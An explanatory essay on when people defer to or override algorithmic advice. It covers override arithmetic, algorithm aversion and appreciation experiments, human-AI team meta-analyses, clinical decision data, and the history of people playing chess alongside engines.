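# Human deference to algorithmic recommendations: when people follow a model they cannot understand, and when that trust is warranted

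## What it means to follow a model you cannot understand

People now act every day on the output of systems whose reasoning they cannot follow. A driver turns where a navigation app points, a chess player learns a move because an engine rates it highly, and a doctor orders a scan because a program flagged the patient. *Deference* means believing or acting on such an output because the system gave it, without working out the reasons oneself. A driver who already knows that the bridge is closed does not defer to the app when she takes the detour it shows. A mathematician who has checked every line of a computer's proof does not defer either. Philosophers disagree about when deference is rational, but most practical cases need only a few definitions and one short calculation.

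Deference is closely related to trust, but one can occur without the other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that an observer can record. A person may have to use a system they distrust, or may trust one warmly because its answers happen to match their own.

A model is *opaque* to a user who cannot follow how it gets from input to output. This can be because the model is secret or because it is too complex. A lender may keep its credit-scoring formula private, although an applicant could work through it by hand if the lender published it. Anyone can download an open language model and inspect its billions of numbers, but nobody can tell from them why it gave the answer it did. Publishing a model ends the secrecy but does almost nothing about the complexity, so a developer can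 fully meet a demand for "transparency" without making the model any easier for the user to understand.

An opaque system can still be accurate, and people can still score its answers. A system's *track record* is its scored past performance on cases like the present one, and for an opaque model this is usually the best evidence a user can get. But a good record on routine cases may be little evidence of how the model will perform on an unusual one.

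### Who decides

Engineers have long used scales to grade how work is divided between people and machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

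People use such systems in roughly three ways. The system may advise while a person decides, it may propose an action for a person to approve or refuse, or it may act alone, with at most someone watching. These arrangements differ in how much a person must do before the system's mistake takes effect. When the system only advises, a mistake has no effect until someone acts on it. When it proposes an action, the person has only to say yes, and may never see the options the system passed over. When it acts alone, a mistake takes effect before anyone has judged it.

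Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose how much an agent involves its user, whatever the agent's capability, and can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each step. At the approver level, an agent asks for approval only in risk scenarios that someone specified in advance, so the user doesn't review actions outside those scenarios.

A *human check* is a person who can see what a system is about to do, judge it and stop it in time. Someone who approves two hundred requests an hour without reading them is not a human check. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act tries to set out part of what the role needs. In the European Commission's text, it requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe halt. The ability to halt a system helps only if the overseer can use it before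 the harm is done. The Article 14 duties do not bind anyone yet, because legislators postponed them in July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

### Four outcomes of advice

A person can follow a model's advice or *override* it, meaning act against it. Following wrong advice is *overreliance*, and overriding right advice is *underreliance*. The desired outcomes are following right advice and overriding wrong advice.

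These words describe single events, but researchers also have names for the tendencies that may lie behind them. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking at other available evidence. *Algorithm aversion* is preferring a human's judgement to an algorithm's even though the algorithm is at least as accurate. *Algorithm appreciation* is giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm. One instance of overreliance does not prove any of these tendencies. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that overreliance is something a person does, usually without meaning to, and that time pressure can produce it as well as excessive trust.

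A recent experiment shows all four outcomes with numbers attached. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each participant saw 16 listings together with advice from GPT-5.1, a language model made by OpenAI. Three car experts had settled the correct answers beforehand, and the researchers picked the listings so that the advice was right on exactly 75% of them. Pooled over all versions of the experiment, the decisions fell out like this:

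| | Person follows | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 54.2% | 20.8% (underreliance) |
| Advice is wrong | 15.3% (overreliance) | 9.7% |

The participants were right 63.9% of the time, the sum of the top-left and bottom-right cells. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always copied the advice.

The experiment also shows why how often people follow a model is a poor measure of success. Some participants saw only the model's verdict. Others also saw an explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, or all of these. Participants with the fullest display followed right advice more often than those who saw only the verdict (77.4% against 67.8%), but they overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). They were more accurate overall (66.9% against 61.8%) because the advice was right more often than not and they followed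 more of it, not because they were better at telling good advice from bad. With a bad enough model, the same display would have lowered their accuracy.

We can learn little about the accuracy of people's decisions just from how often they follow a model. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an extreme example. Suppose a system is right two times in three and people follow it two times in three. They are right every time if they override exactly its errors, but only one time in three if every recommendation they override is correct.

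A person can also follow a model's recommendation without deferring to it, if they would have said "overpriced" anyway. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the level of reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own answer. Measuring this requires recording the person's answer before they see the recommendation, as 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis did. The used-car study did not, so its table shows agreement but cannot separate participants who deferred from those who reached the same view themselves.

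### The override calculation

A person has to choose between their own answer and a model's only when the two differ. Suppose the model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and the person 70% of the time. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, and the model and the person are each as accurate on the "yes" cases as on the "no" cases. Their errors are independent, so when the model is wrong, the person is no more or less likely than usual to be wrong.

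They can disagree in two ways. Either the model is right and the person wrong, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, or the model is wrong and the person right, with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. So they disagree on 34% of questions, and when they do, the model is right with probability

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 79%.

The person should defer to the model, even though they are a fairly good judge and the model will be wrong in about one disagreement in five.

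Now suppose the person is right 95% of the time on this kind of case, while the model stays at 90%. The model is right and the person wrong in 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 of cases, and the person is right and the model wrong in 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. When they disagree, the model is right only 0.045 / 0.14, or about 32%, of the time, so the person is right more often by overriding it.

In general, if the model is right with probability m and the person with probability h, the model is the better bet when m(1 − h) is larger than h(1 − m), which simplifies to m > h. Under these assumptions, the better choice is whichever of the two is more accurate on the case at hand. Understanding the model's reasons is not part of the formula, so it matters only if it changes what the person believes about m on this case or improves h.

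A model's track record shows its average accuracy. Some systems also attach a probability to each answer, which is more useful if the probabilities are well *calibrated*, meaning they match how often the events happen. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A model that is right 90% of the time overall may give today's answer only a 60% chance of being right. If that figure is well calibrated, a person who is right 70% of the time on such cases should override the model.

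If the AI is right in 79% of disagreements, someone who always defers to it is doing the best they can, but will still follow a wrong answer in the other 21%. Simply counting the wrong answers people follow would classify each of these as overreliance. Guo and colleagues object that such counts don't separate bad luck from bad judgement. They instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows the probabilities. They divide the loss relative to that ideal into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. The distinction is useful in practice because telling people how accurate a model is may fix reliance loss but not discrimination loss.

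### When the assumptions fail

The even starting odds matter more than they seem to. Suppose the accuracies are still 90% and 70%, but the disease affects one person in a hundred. If the model says "ill" and the doctor says "healthy", the chance that the model is right is under 4%, because healthy patients are so common that the model's false alarms far outnumber the true cases it detects. The more accurate judge can still be the one more likely to be wrong in a particular disagreement if its answer was very unlikely to begin with.

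Wrongly following a model and wrongly refusing it can also do different amounts of harm. At 79% the odds are 27 to 7 in the model's favour, so following is the better choice until wrongly following is about 3.9 times as bad as wrongly refusing. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes a setting where the ratio could well be that high. A community health worker who rejects a chatbot's correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and colleagues, but one who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. If giving the wrong dose is five times as bad as rejecting a correct answer, the worker should refuse advice that is 79% likely to be right. This assumes the fallback is decent; where usual care is poor, refusing good advice is no longer the cautious option.

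*Correlated errors* are errors that two judges, or many users of one system, make on the same cases. Suppose the model and the person are both wrong on 8% of questions, rather than the 3% expected under independence, perhaps because the same misleading feature leads both to the wrong answer. This strengthens the case for deferring to the model, which is now right in 22 of every 24 disagreements. But agreement becomes weaker evidence, because an answer on which both agree is right about 89% of the time, no better than the model alone, compared with about 95% under independence. The person also becomes a much weaker check on the model, since they now get the right answer on only a fifth of its mistakes, down from 70%.

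People do not seem to allow for the chance that AI systems agree because they share an error. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with the help of two AI systems. Wrong advice misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, but the figure rose above 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. The problem grows when institutions share a system. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that hospitals or public agencies that buy the same AI can fail together, and the override calculation does not capture this risk, because each user may be right to defer.

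### Broken legs

The standard reason to override a model comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared the judgement of clinicians with that of simple formulas. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would then override the formula, because broken legs are so rare that none appeared in the data behind it. A *broken-leg case* is one in which the person knows a rare, decisive fact that is missing from the model.

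Knowing about the broken leg makes the person far more accurate than the model in this one case. The person only needs to know what went into the formula, not how it works, and need not be a better judge in general. Opaque models are a problem here because a user who cannot tell whether the system already took a fact into account may count it twice.

The danger is that people will see broken legs, or facts that justify overriding the model, where there are none. Every patient, house or job applicant has some detail that seems special. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and 20 of its 100 errors are true broken legs, all of which the person spots. Overriding only those raises the score to 920. But suppose the person also overrides the model in a tenth of the remaining 980 cases because of details that don't matter. Those 98 extra overrides spoil about 90 right answers and fix about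 8 wrong ones by luck. The score drops to about 838, well below the model's own 900. In medicine, where researchers have compared clinicians with formulas for decades, this is a large part of the argument for not overriding the formula.

On a yes-or-no question where both kinds of error are equally bad, a habit of overriding the model helps only if more than half of the overrides correct its mistakes. In the used-car experiment, about 32% of participants' overrides did. Overriding at random would have given 25%, so the participants did notice something useful in the listings, but they acted on it far too often. Few people know their own figure, though anyone can find it by recording their overrides and scoring them later.

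## Experiments on who follows an algorithm and who refuses

In some experiments, people abandon a model that forecasts better than they do. In others, they give advice more weight when they think an algorithm produced it. Differences in what participants knew about the algorithm when they chose explain most of this apparent conflict. Whether a machine's help makes people more accurate is a separate question that depends largely on whether the person or the machine was better to begin with.

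### Seeing a model make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people in a university laboratory to act as admissions officers for a business school. Participants saw eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted the applicant's later percentile rank among classmates. The researchers also told them about a statistical model that used the same eight facts. This ruled out broken-leg cases, in which a person has relevant information that the model lacks.

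The experiment began with 15 practice forecasts. One group made forecasts and then saw the true results, a second saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then had to choose either their own forecasts or the model's for all ten of the next applicants, and earned a dollar for each chosen forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

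In a later version, 1,036 people recruited online predicted how US states rank by number of departing airline passengers, with pay depending on a single forecast. Two reanalyses of the public data, *An example data analysis* for the admissions task and *Reproducing the original findings* for the airline task, give the share of each group that chose the model:

| What participants had seen | Admissions task | Airline task |
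|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 65% | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 63% | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |

Every group would have done better on average by using the model. In the admissions task, participants who saw both their own and the model's practice forecasts missed by 26.7 percentiles on average, while the model missed by 23.1. Neither did much better than answering "50" every time, which would miss by about 25 if the applicants were spread evenly. The model's advantage was larger in the airline task, where it missed by 4.4 ranks on average and participants missed by 8.3. Seeing the model's forecasts deterred fewer people from using it in that task, perhaps because it was visibly accurate, but the two experiments also differed in their pay and participants.

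Some loss of confidence was reasonable among people who saw only the model's forecasts, since they learned that it made large errors but nothing about their own. The choices of those who saw both are harder to defend. Across the five experiments, 83% of them saw the model outperform the human forecaster during practice. In the admissions task, even those who had seen it do better chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. Pride in one's own forecasts cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared when participants chose between the model and a stranger.

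Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people forgive human errors more readily than a machine's. Seeing the model perform lowered participants' confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one. Inflated expectations probably contributed. In the airline task, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but the true figure was 6. They expected to get about 17 right themselves and would have got 2.

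Later work by Dietvorst offers other explanations. One experiment, described by Chicago Booth, suggests that people ask whether an algorithm will meet a target they have in mind, when they should ask whether it will do better than they would. Participants who had heard that the algorithm usually fell short of their goal kept their own forecasts, even when they believed the algorithm was more accurate. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti found that people like to take risks, accepting a higher chance of very bad forecasts in return for a higher chance of very good ones. This explanation does not fit the airline task well, because many participants there rejected the model even though they thought it was more likely than they were to produce a perfect forecast.

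### Letting people adjust the forecast

People were much more willing to use an algorithm when they could make limited changes to its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test and told them that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts with their own.

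The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a second experiment, 47% of participants accepted the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with 5 percentiles and 68% with 2. Two percentiles is very little compared with the model's error of 17.5, and participants given that limit used only 1.3 on average. Participants seem to have wanted some say over the forecasts, however small.

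Participants who could adjust the forecasts made smaller errors and earned more because more of them relied on the model. This benefit did not depend on the quality of their adjustments. Allowing adjustments is therefore attractive where people would otherwise refuse a good model, but it would not help people who already follow a model too readily.

Other kinds of control work less reliably. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) repeated the experiment with adjustable forecasts and added versions in which people influenced how the model was built. Choosing the algorithm used to train the model reduced aversion, but changing which factors the model used did not. Combining control over the model with control over its forecasts worked no better than either alone.

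### The same advice under two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked participants for an answer, showed them a piece of advice, and then asked for a final answer. Everyone received the same number as advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the advice was an average of many earlier participants' answers, and averaging is a simple algorithm.

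The *weight of advice* measures how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

In one task, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then could revise their guess after seeing advice of 163 pounds. The weight they gave the advice was measured as the percentage of the gap between their first guess and the advice that they closed. It averaged 45% when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's and 30% when it was labelled as other people's. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would end at 152 with the algorithm's advice and 149 with other people's. The man weighed 164 pounds, so moving further towards the advice also brought participants closer to the truth.

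The difference also appeared in less mathematical tasks. It was 37% against 21% for predicting songs' chart positions, and 38% against 26% for predicting how attractive and funny one person would find another. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they wrongly expected people to prefer the human advice.

People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little. If two people are equally good judges, each should usually move about halfway towards the other's estimate, because averaging cancels part of their errors. In a further experiment, some participants received one random person's guess and gave it a weight of 24%. Others received an algorithm's answer based on 314 people's guesses and gave it 34%, though they should have adopted it almost entirely. The second group therefore fell much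 further short of the ideal weight.

These results are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and most people in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments who had seen no forecasts also chose the model. The measures also differ, because moving an estimate a third of the way towards advice is a smaller commitment than letting a model determine ten answers.

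### Confidence in one's own answer

People are much more willing to choose an algorithm over a stranger's judgment than over their own. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone how the model had performed. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88% chose the model, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own. Participants rated the model as equally trustworthy in both versions, so the difference came from their opinion of themselves.

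Anything that raises people's confidence in their own forecasts can make them use a model less. In one of Dietvorst and colleagues' admissions experiments, some participants earned a dollar for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, which is much easier than coming within 5. They became more confident in their own forecasts and chose the model less often, though they thought no less of it.

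Professional experience had a similar effect. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions and advice to 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice was labelled as an algorithm's, their final forecasts were less accurate than the public's. That comparison rests on only three forecasts, though, and on one of them the advice was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to an event that happened.

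Schaffer and colleagues (2019), in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, found the same thing among people who merely thought they knew the task. In their experiment, 529 people played a game of repeated two-way choices with help from a computer assistant, whose error rate the researchers varied. Players who said they were familiar with this kind of game reported more trust in the assistant but followed it less. Confident players neglected its advice even when it was always right, so some of the people who most need advice may ignore it. Explanations of the advice persuaded only those who reported very little familiarity.

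### Which tasks people want a machine to do

The task also matters. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025) pooled 163 studies that compared reactions to AI and to humans. They argue that people consider whether the AI is more capable than a human at the task and whether the task calls for treating someone as an individual. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary, as in detecting fraud (average d = 0.27, where d measures a difference in standard deviations). When either condition failed, as in therapy or job interviews, people preferred the human (average d = −0.50).

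This account can also accommodate the older findings. A person who watches a model make mistakes may come to see it as less capable, and so move from the first situation to the second.

Appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms without a body. It was also stronger in countries with low unemployment and when researchers measured attitudes rather than behaviour. The last difference seriously limits what we can conclude about deference, because someone may speak well of an AI and then not follow it, as Schaffer and colleagues' confident players did. The framework also concerns how capable an AI seems, so we cannot tell from the averages whether a preference for human therapists is well founded.

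### What people achieve with a machine's help

Aversion and appreciation describe what people do with advice, while a separate group of studies measures how accurate people are after receiving it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone, and how well the two performed together.

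The combination of person and algorithm did better than people alone by a fairly large margin (g = 0.64, where g is an effect size similar to d). But it did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If only accuracy mattered, it would have been better on average to use just the stronger one. Researchers call it *synergy* when a combination beats both of its members, and on average there was none.

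The average hides a sharp divide. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, which used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy for both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
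| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. A rough calculation illustrates this, assuming that the person's and the AI's errors are independent and that people keep any answer on which both agree. In the hotel task, exactly one of the two is then right on about 48% of the reviews. To reach 69% accuracy overall, people must have picked the right side in about 60% of those cases. Always siding with the AI would have been right in 69% of them. In the bird task, exactly one is right on about 36% of the images, and people must have picked the right side in about 86% of those cases. Always trusting themselves would have been right in 61% of them.

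People who are right 55% of the time can barely tell a fake review from a real one, so they have little to go on when they disagree with the AI. Its advice still raised their success rate by 14 points. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether the realistic alternative is a person alone or an AI alone.

Results also varied by task. Combinations showed performance losses when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and apparent gains when people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The second estimate comes from only 34 effects, and the true effect could be zero. Whether the AI explained its advice or stated its confidence made no significant difference on average.

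The results varied widely across experiments, so −0.23 is a poor guide to any particular workplace. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the experiments provide little evidence about other ways to divide the work. Most experiments with chatbots were also done later.

### Whether feedback helps

Most participants in these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, recorded how the experiments in the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis worked. In the typical experiment, participants saw about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and were never told the correct answers. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

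Conditions with feedback tended to show better results (g = 0.12, compared with −0.17 without feedback), although either estimate could plausibly be zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its advice (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the advice was right.

This evidence is promising but thin. The 0.30 figure comes from 24 effects, with a plausible range of −0.18 to 0.48. None of the papers randomly assigned whether participants received feedback, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways that mattered.

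Feedback helped here but drove people away from a better model in the admissions task, where they had to accept or reject the model for all ten applicants and so had no use for learning where it was strong or weak. The outcomes in that task were also noisy, and Berger and colleagues point out that people learn little from noisy feedback. In the three studies with suitable data, they found that participants learned to side with a better AI only when the cases contained useful signals about who was right.

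### When a combination beats both of its members

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) worked out exactly what synergy requires. They record each case as three digits, which show whether the person, the machine and the final decision, in that order, were right (1) or wrong (0). In a good override (101), the person was right and rejected the machine's wrong answer. In a bad override (010), the person was wrong and rejected the machine's right answer. Switching to the machine's answer is good when it corrects the person's mistake (011) and bad when it replaces a right answer with a wrong one (100).

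Assume that whenever person and machine agree, their shared answer becomes the final decision. The final decision can then differ in accuracy from the machine only through overrides, and from the person only through switches:

final accuracy − machine's accuracy = P(101) − P(010)

final accuracy − person's accuracy = P(011) − P(100)

Synergy requires good overrides to outnumber bad ones, which Campagner and colleagues call *human correction*, and good switches to outnumber bad ones, which they call *algorithmic correction*. If the machine is more accurate than the person, human correction is enough, because a decision process that beats the machine also beats the person. The rule that more than half of a person's overrides must be right is therefore proven sufficient in this case.

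The mathematics is close to bookkeeping, but it identifies what to count. Campagner and colleagues applied it to seven sets of clinical decisions in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then decided. Their counts yield the last column here, the share of overrides that were right:

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk (endoscopy) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
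| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

Synergy appeared in the last three tasks, where clinicians were at least as accurate as the AI, but in none of the four where the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern. The spinal result is the most striking but the least secure, since it rests on 288 decisions by seven surgeons. It also violates the assumption about agreement, because the surgeons sometimes rejected an answer after both they and the AI had chosen it.

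Counts from Campagner and colleagues suggest that clinicians in the four failures fell short of the AI's accuracy mainly because they rejected too much good advice. In those tasks, clinicians who disagreed with the AI kept their own answer between 68% and 87% of the time. They kept it in about 85% of cases or more when they had been right and the AI wrong, but switched in at most 41% of cases when they had been wrong and the AI right. These results don't fit Campagner and colleagues' own explanation, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

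## Chess and Go engines

Chess players have dealt with machines stronger than themselves for longer than almost anyone else, and game results measure how well both play. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls beating 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg in 1985. Twelve years later, as world champion, he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue, and by 2010 a $50 program for a home PC could easily beat most grandmasters. For some years in between, a strong player could still improve on an engine's choices, but that is now very hard in an ordinary game. Deference to an engine still fails in a few kinds of situation, some of which a stronger engine would not fix.

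### A move and a number

Given a position, a chess engine outputs a move and an evaluation in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. An evaluation of +100 means that White's advantage is worth about one pawn. This number applies to a particular sequence of best moves for both sides, called the *principal variation* (Barthelemy, 2025, *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*).

A chess engine scores a position by combining search with an evaluation function. The search plays out possible continuations, the function scores the positions they lead to, and the engine works backwards from those scores, assuming each side always chooses its best move. Deep Blue searched about 200 million possibilities a second. People then wrote the evaluation function by hand, with rules such as "a knight is worth three pawns" and smaller adjustments for features such as a rook on an open file.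 *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) describes the change that came in 2017 with DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of the game and developed its own evaluation by playing against itself. It then beat Stockfish, the strongest engine of the time, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses.

Deep Blue scored positions using rules that a player could read, though nobody could apply them billions of times as the machine did. A neural network's score for even a single position comes without a readable reason. The player can still step through the principal variation, the engine's best line of play for both sides. If it ends in checkmate within a few moves, they can check every reply themselves and don't need to defer. Usually, though, it ends in a position that looks roughly level, and the player has to take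 the engine's score on trust.

In simple chess endings, advice from databases called tablebases is never wrong, even when people can't understand it. Tablebases hold the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. Miller and colleagues note that the best moves in these positions can still look outright weird to a human expert.

### Teams of people and engines

In 1998 Kasparov tried a new format, Advanced Chess, in León, Spain. He and Veselin Topalov each had a PC they could consult during play. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov thought this was because the computers caught tactical mistakes for both players, which wiped out his advantage in calculation. Ten games across two matches are too few to establish that, and the players had little time to consult their machines, but later data also suggest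 it.

In 2005, the Playchess website held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, did badly against strong players using ordinary laptops. When four entrants were left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster using a computer.

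ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identifies the winners as two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen. Their US ratings, 1685 and 1398, were roughly 1,000 points below those of some of the grandmasters in the field. They ran four commercial engines on three computers and won the final 2.5–1.5 against a grandmaster who had his own computers and a strong colleague. Kasparov attributes their win to their skill at getting the engines to analyze the right positions deeply, and concludes that a weak player with a good process can beat a strong player with a worse one.

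That famous conclusion rests on one tournament and a four-game final. Other events in the series gave less support to the idea that hardware matters little. ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reports victory for a team that used Hydra. In June 2007, a 32-processor computer playing without human help finished first among 112 entrants in the stage before the final, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It came only sixth in the final, which the engine programmer Vasik Rajlich won with his wife Iweta, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007). The best teams were probably still ahead of the best unaided machine, though by much less than in 2005.

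*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 freestyle performances with about as many by unaided computers from 2005 to 2008, using a later engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they played the move Stockfish rated best, but they did slightly worse than the computers on average size of error. People with engines seem to have found the best move more often without being more reliable overall, which matters because one blunder can lose a game.

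Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared the same 112 players in three kinds of tournament: ordinary chess, "centaur" chess and engine chess. Centaur players can consult an engine, while engine-chess players choose and tune a program that then plays by itself. In ordinary games, a player rated about 183 points higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, the rating made almost no difference. Games also became longer and more even, with draws rising from 39% in ordinary chess to 54% in centaur chess and 77% in engine chess.

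Players still differed in how well they played with engines, and this skill was unrelated, or even negatively related, to their chess ability. That supports Kasparov's emphasis on process. It doesn't show that the players improved on their engines, because they were compared only with other people using engines. A player who replaced fewer of the engine's moves with worse ones than their opponent did would also look skilled.

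### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess should give people their best chance to add something to an engine's play, because players have days to think about each move and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the ICCF's 32nd world championship, explains in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how players could, until neural-network engines arrived, beat opponents who also had engines.

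In one game, against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, Edwards, playing White, reached a position from an opening book. The book and the engines of the time recommended castling, because White would come out a pawn ahead. But the resulting ending was a draw, since Black could block the extra pawn on squares that White's bishop could not attack. Edwards instead played a new move that led to an ending with rooks in place of queens, which White could win. The win took another 56 moves, which was too far ahead for the engines to calculate.

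In another game, from 2017, Edwards surprised the Russian correspondence champion Evgeny Lobanov on move 12 with a bishop move that seems at first to lose a piece. It becomes clear that White is winning only a few moves deeper. Edwards picked a move that a quick search would have dismissed, and a longer search showed that it worked. Edwards calls the discovery human-inspired and computer-confirmed, so it was hardly an override of the engine.

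Edwards's game in the world final against Sergey Osipov shows how much harder winning had become. Edwards planned to manoeuvre behind a fixed wall of pawns until Black had to push one particular pawn three times. Forcing the first push took 37 moves. He believed he could force the second too, but that would have taken more than 50 moves, and the rules allow a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. He tried another approach and drew on move 119.

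The winner of the championship finished with two more wins than losses, and Edwards says that one of the wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. When Edwards ran his favorite old games through modern engines, he found serious mistakes in almost all of them.

In the next championship, no one won a game through play. The 33rd final began in November 2022 with 17 players and ended in August 2025. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and 10 wins, all of which resulted from the sudden death of the former champion A. S. Dronov. The ten opponents who received those wins shared the world title. The other six had drawn all their games, including the one against Dronov, and so missed out on it.

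The 34th final has been similar. By August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, all in draws, according to the 2026 *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026). *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the share of draws at about 98% in many tournaments. Organisers have begun testing a scoring system that gives extra credit for a draw with more material left on the board, in the hope of separating the players.

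The override calculation suggests that humans can now add little to an engine's choice of moves. Suppose, for illustration, that a grandmaster finds a sound move in 97% of difficult positions and an early engine does so in 96%, with independent errors. When exactly one of them is right, it is the grandmaster 57% of the time. If the engine improves to 99.9%, that share falls to 3%, even though the grandmaster plays as well as before. The engine now makes very few mistakes for the grandmaster to correct, and they are hard to tell apart from the far more common cases where the grandmaster is wrong.

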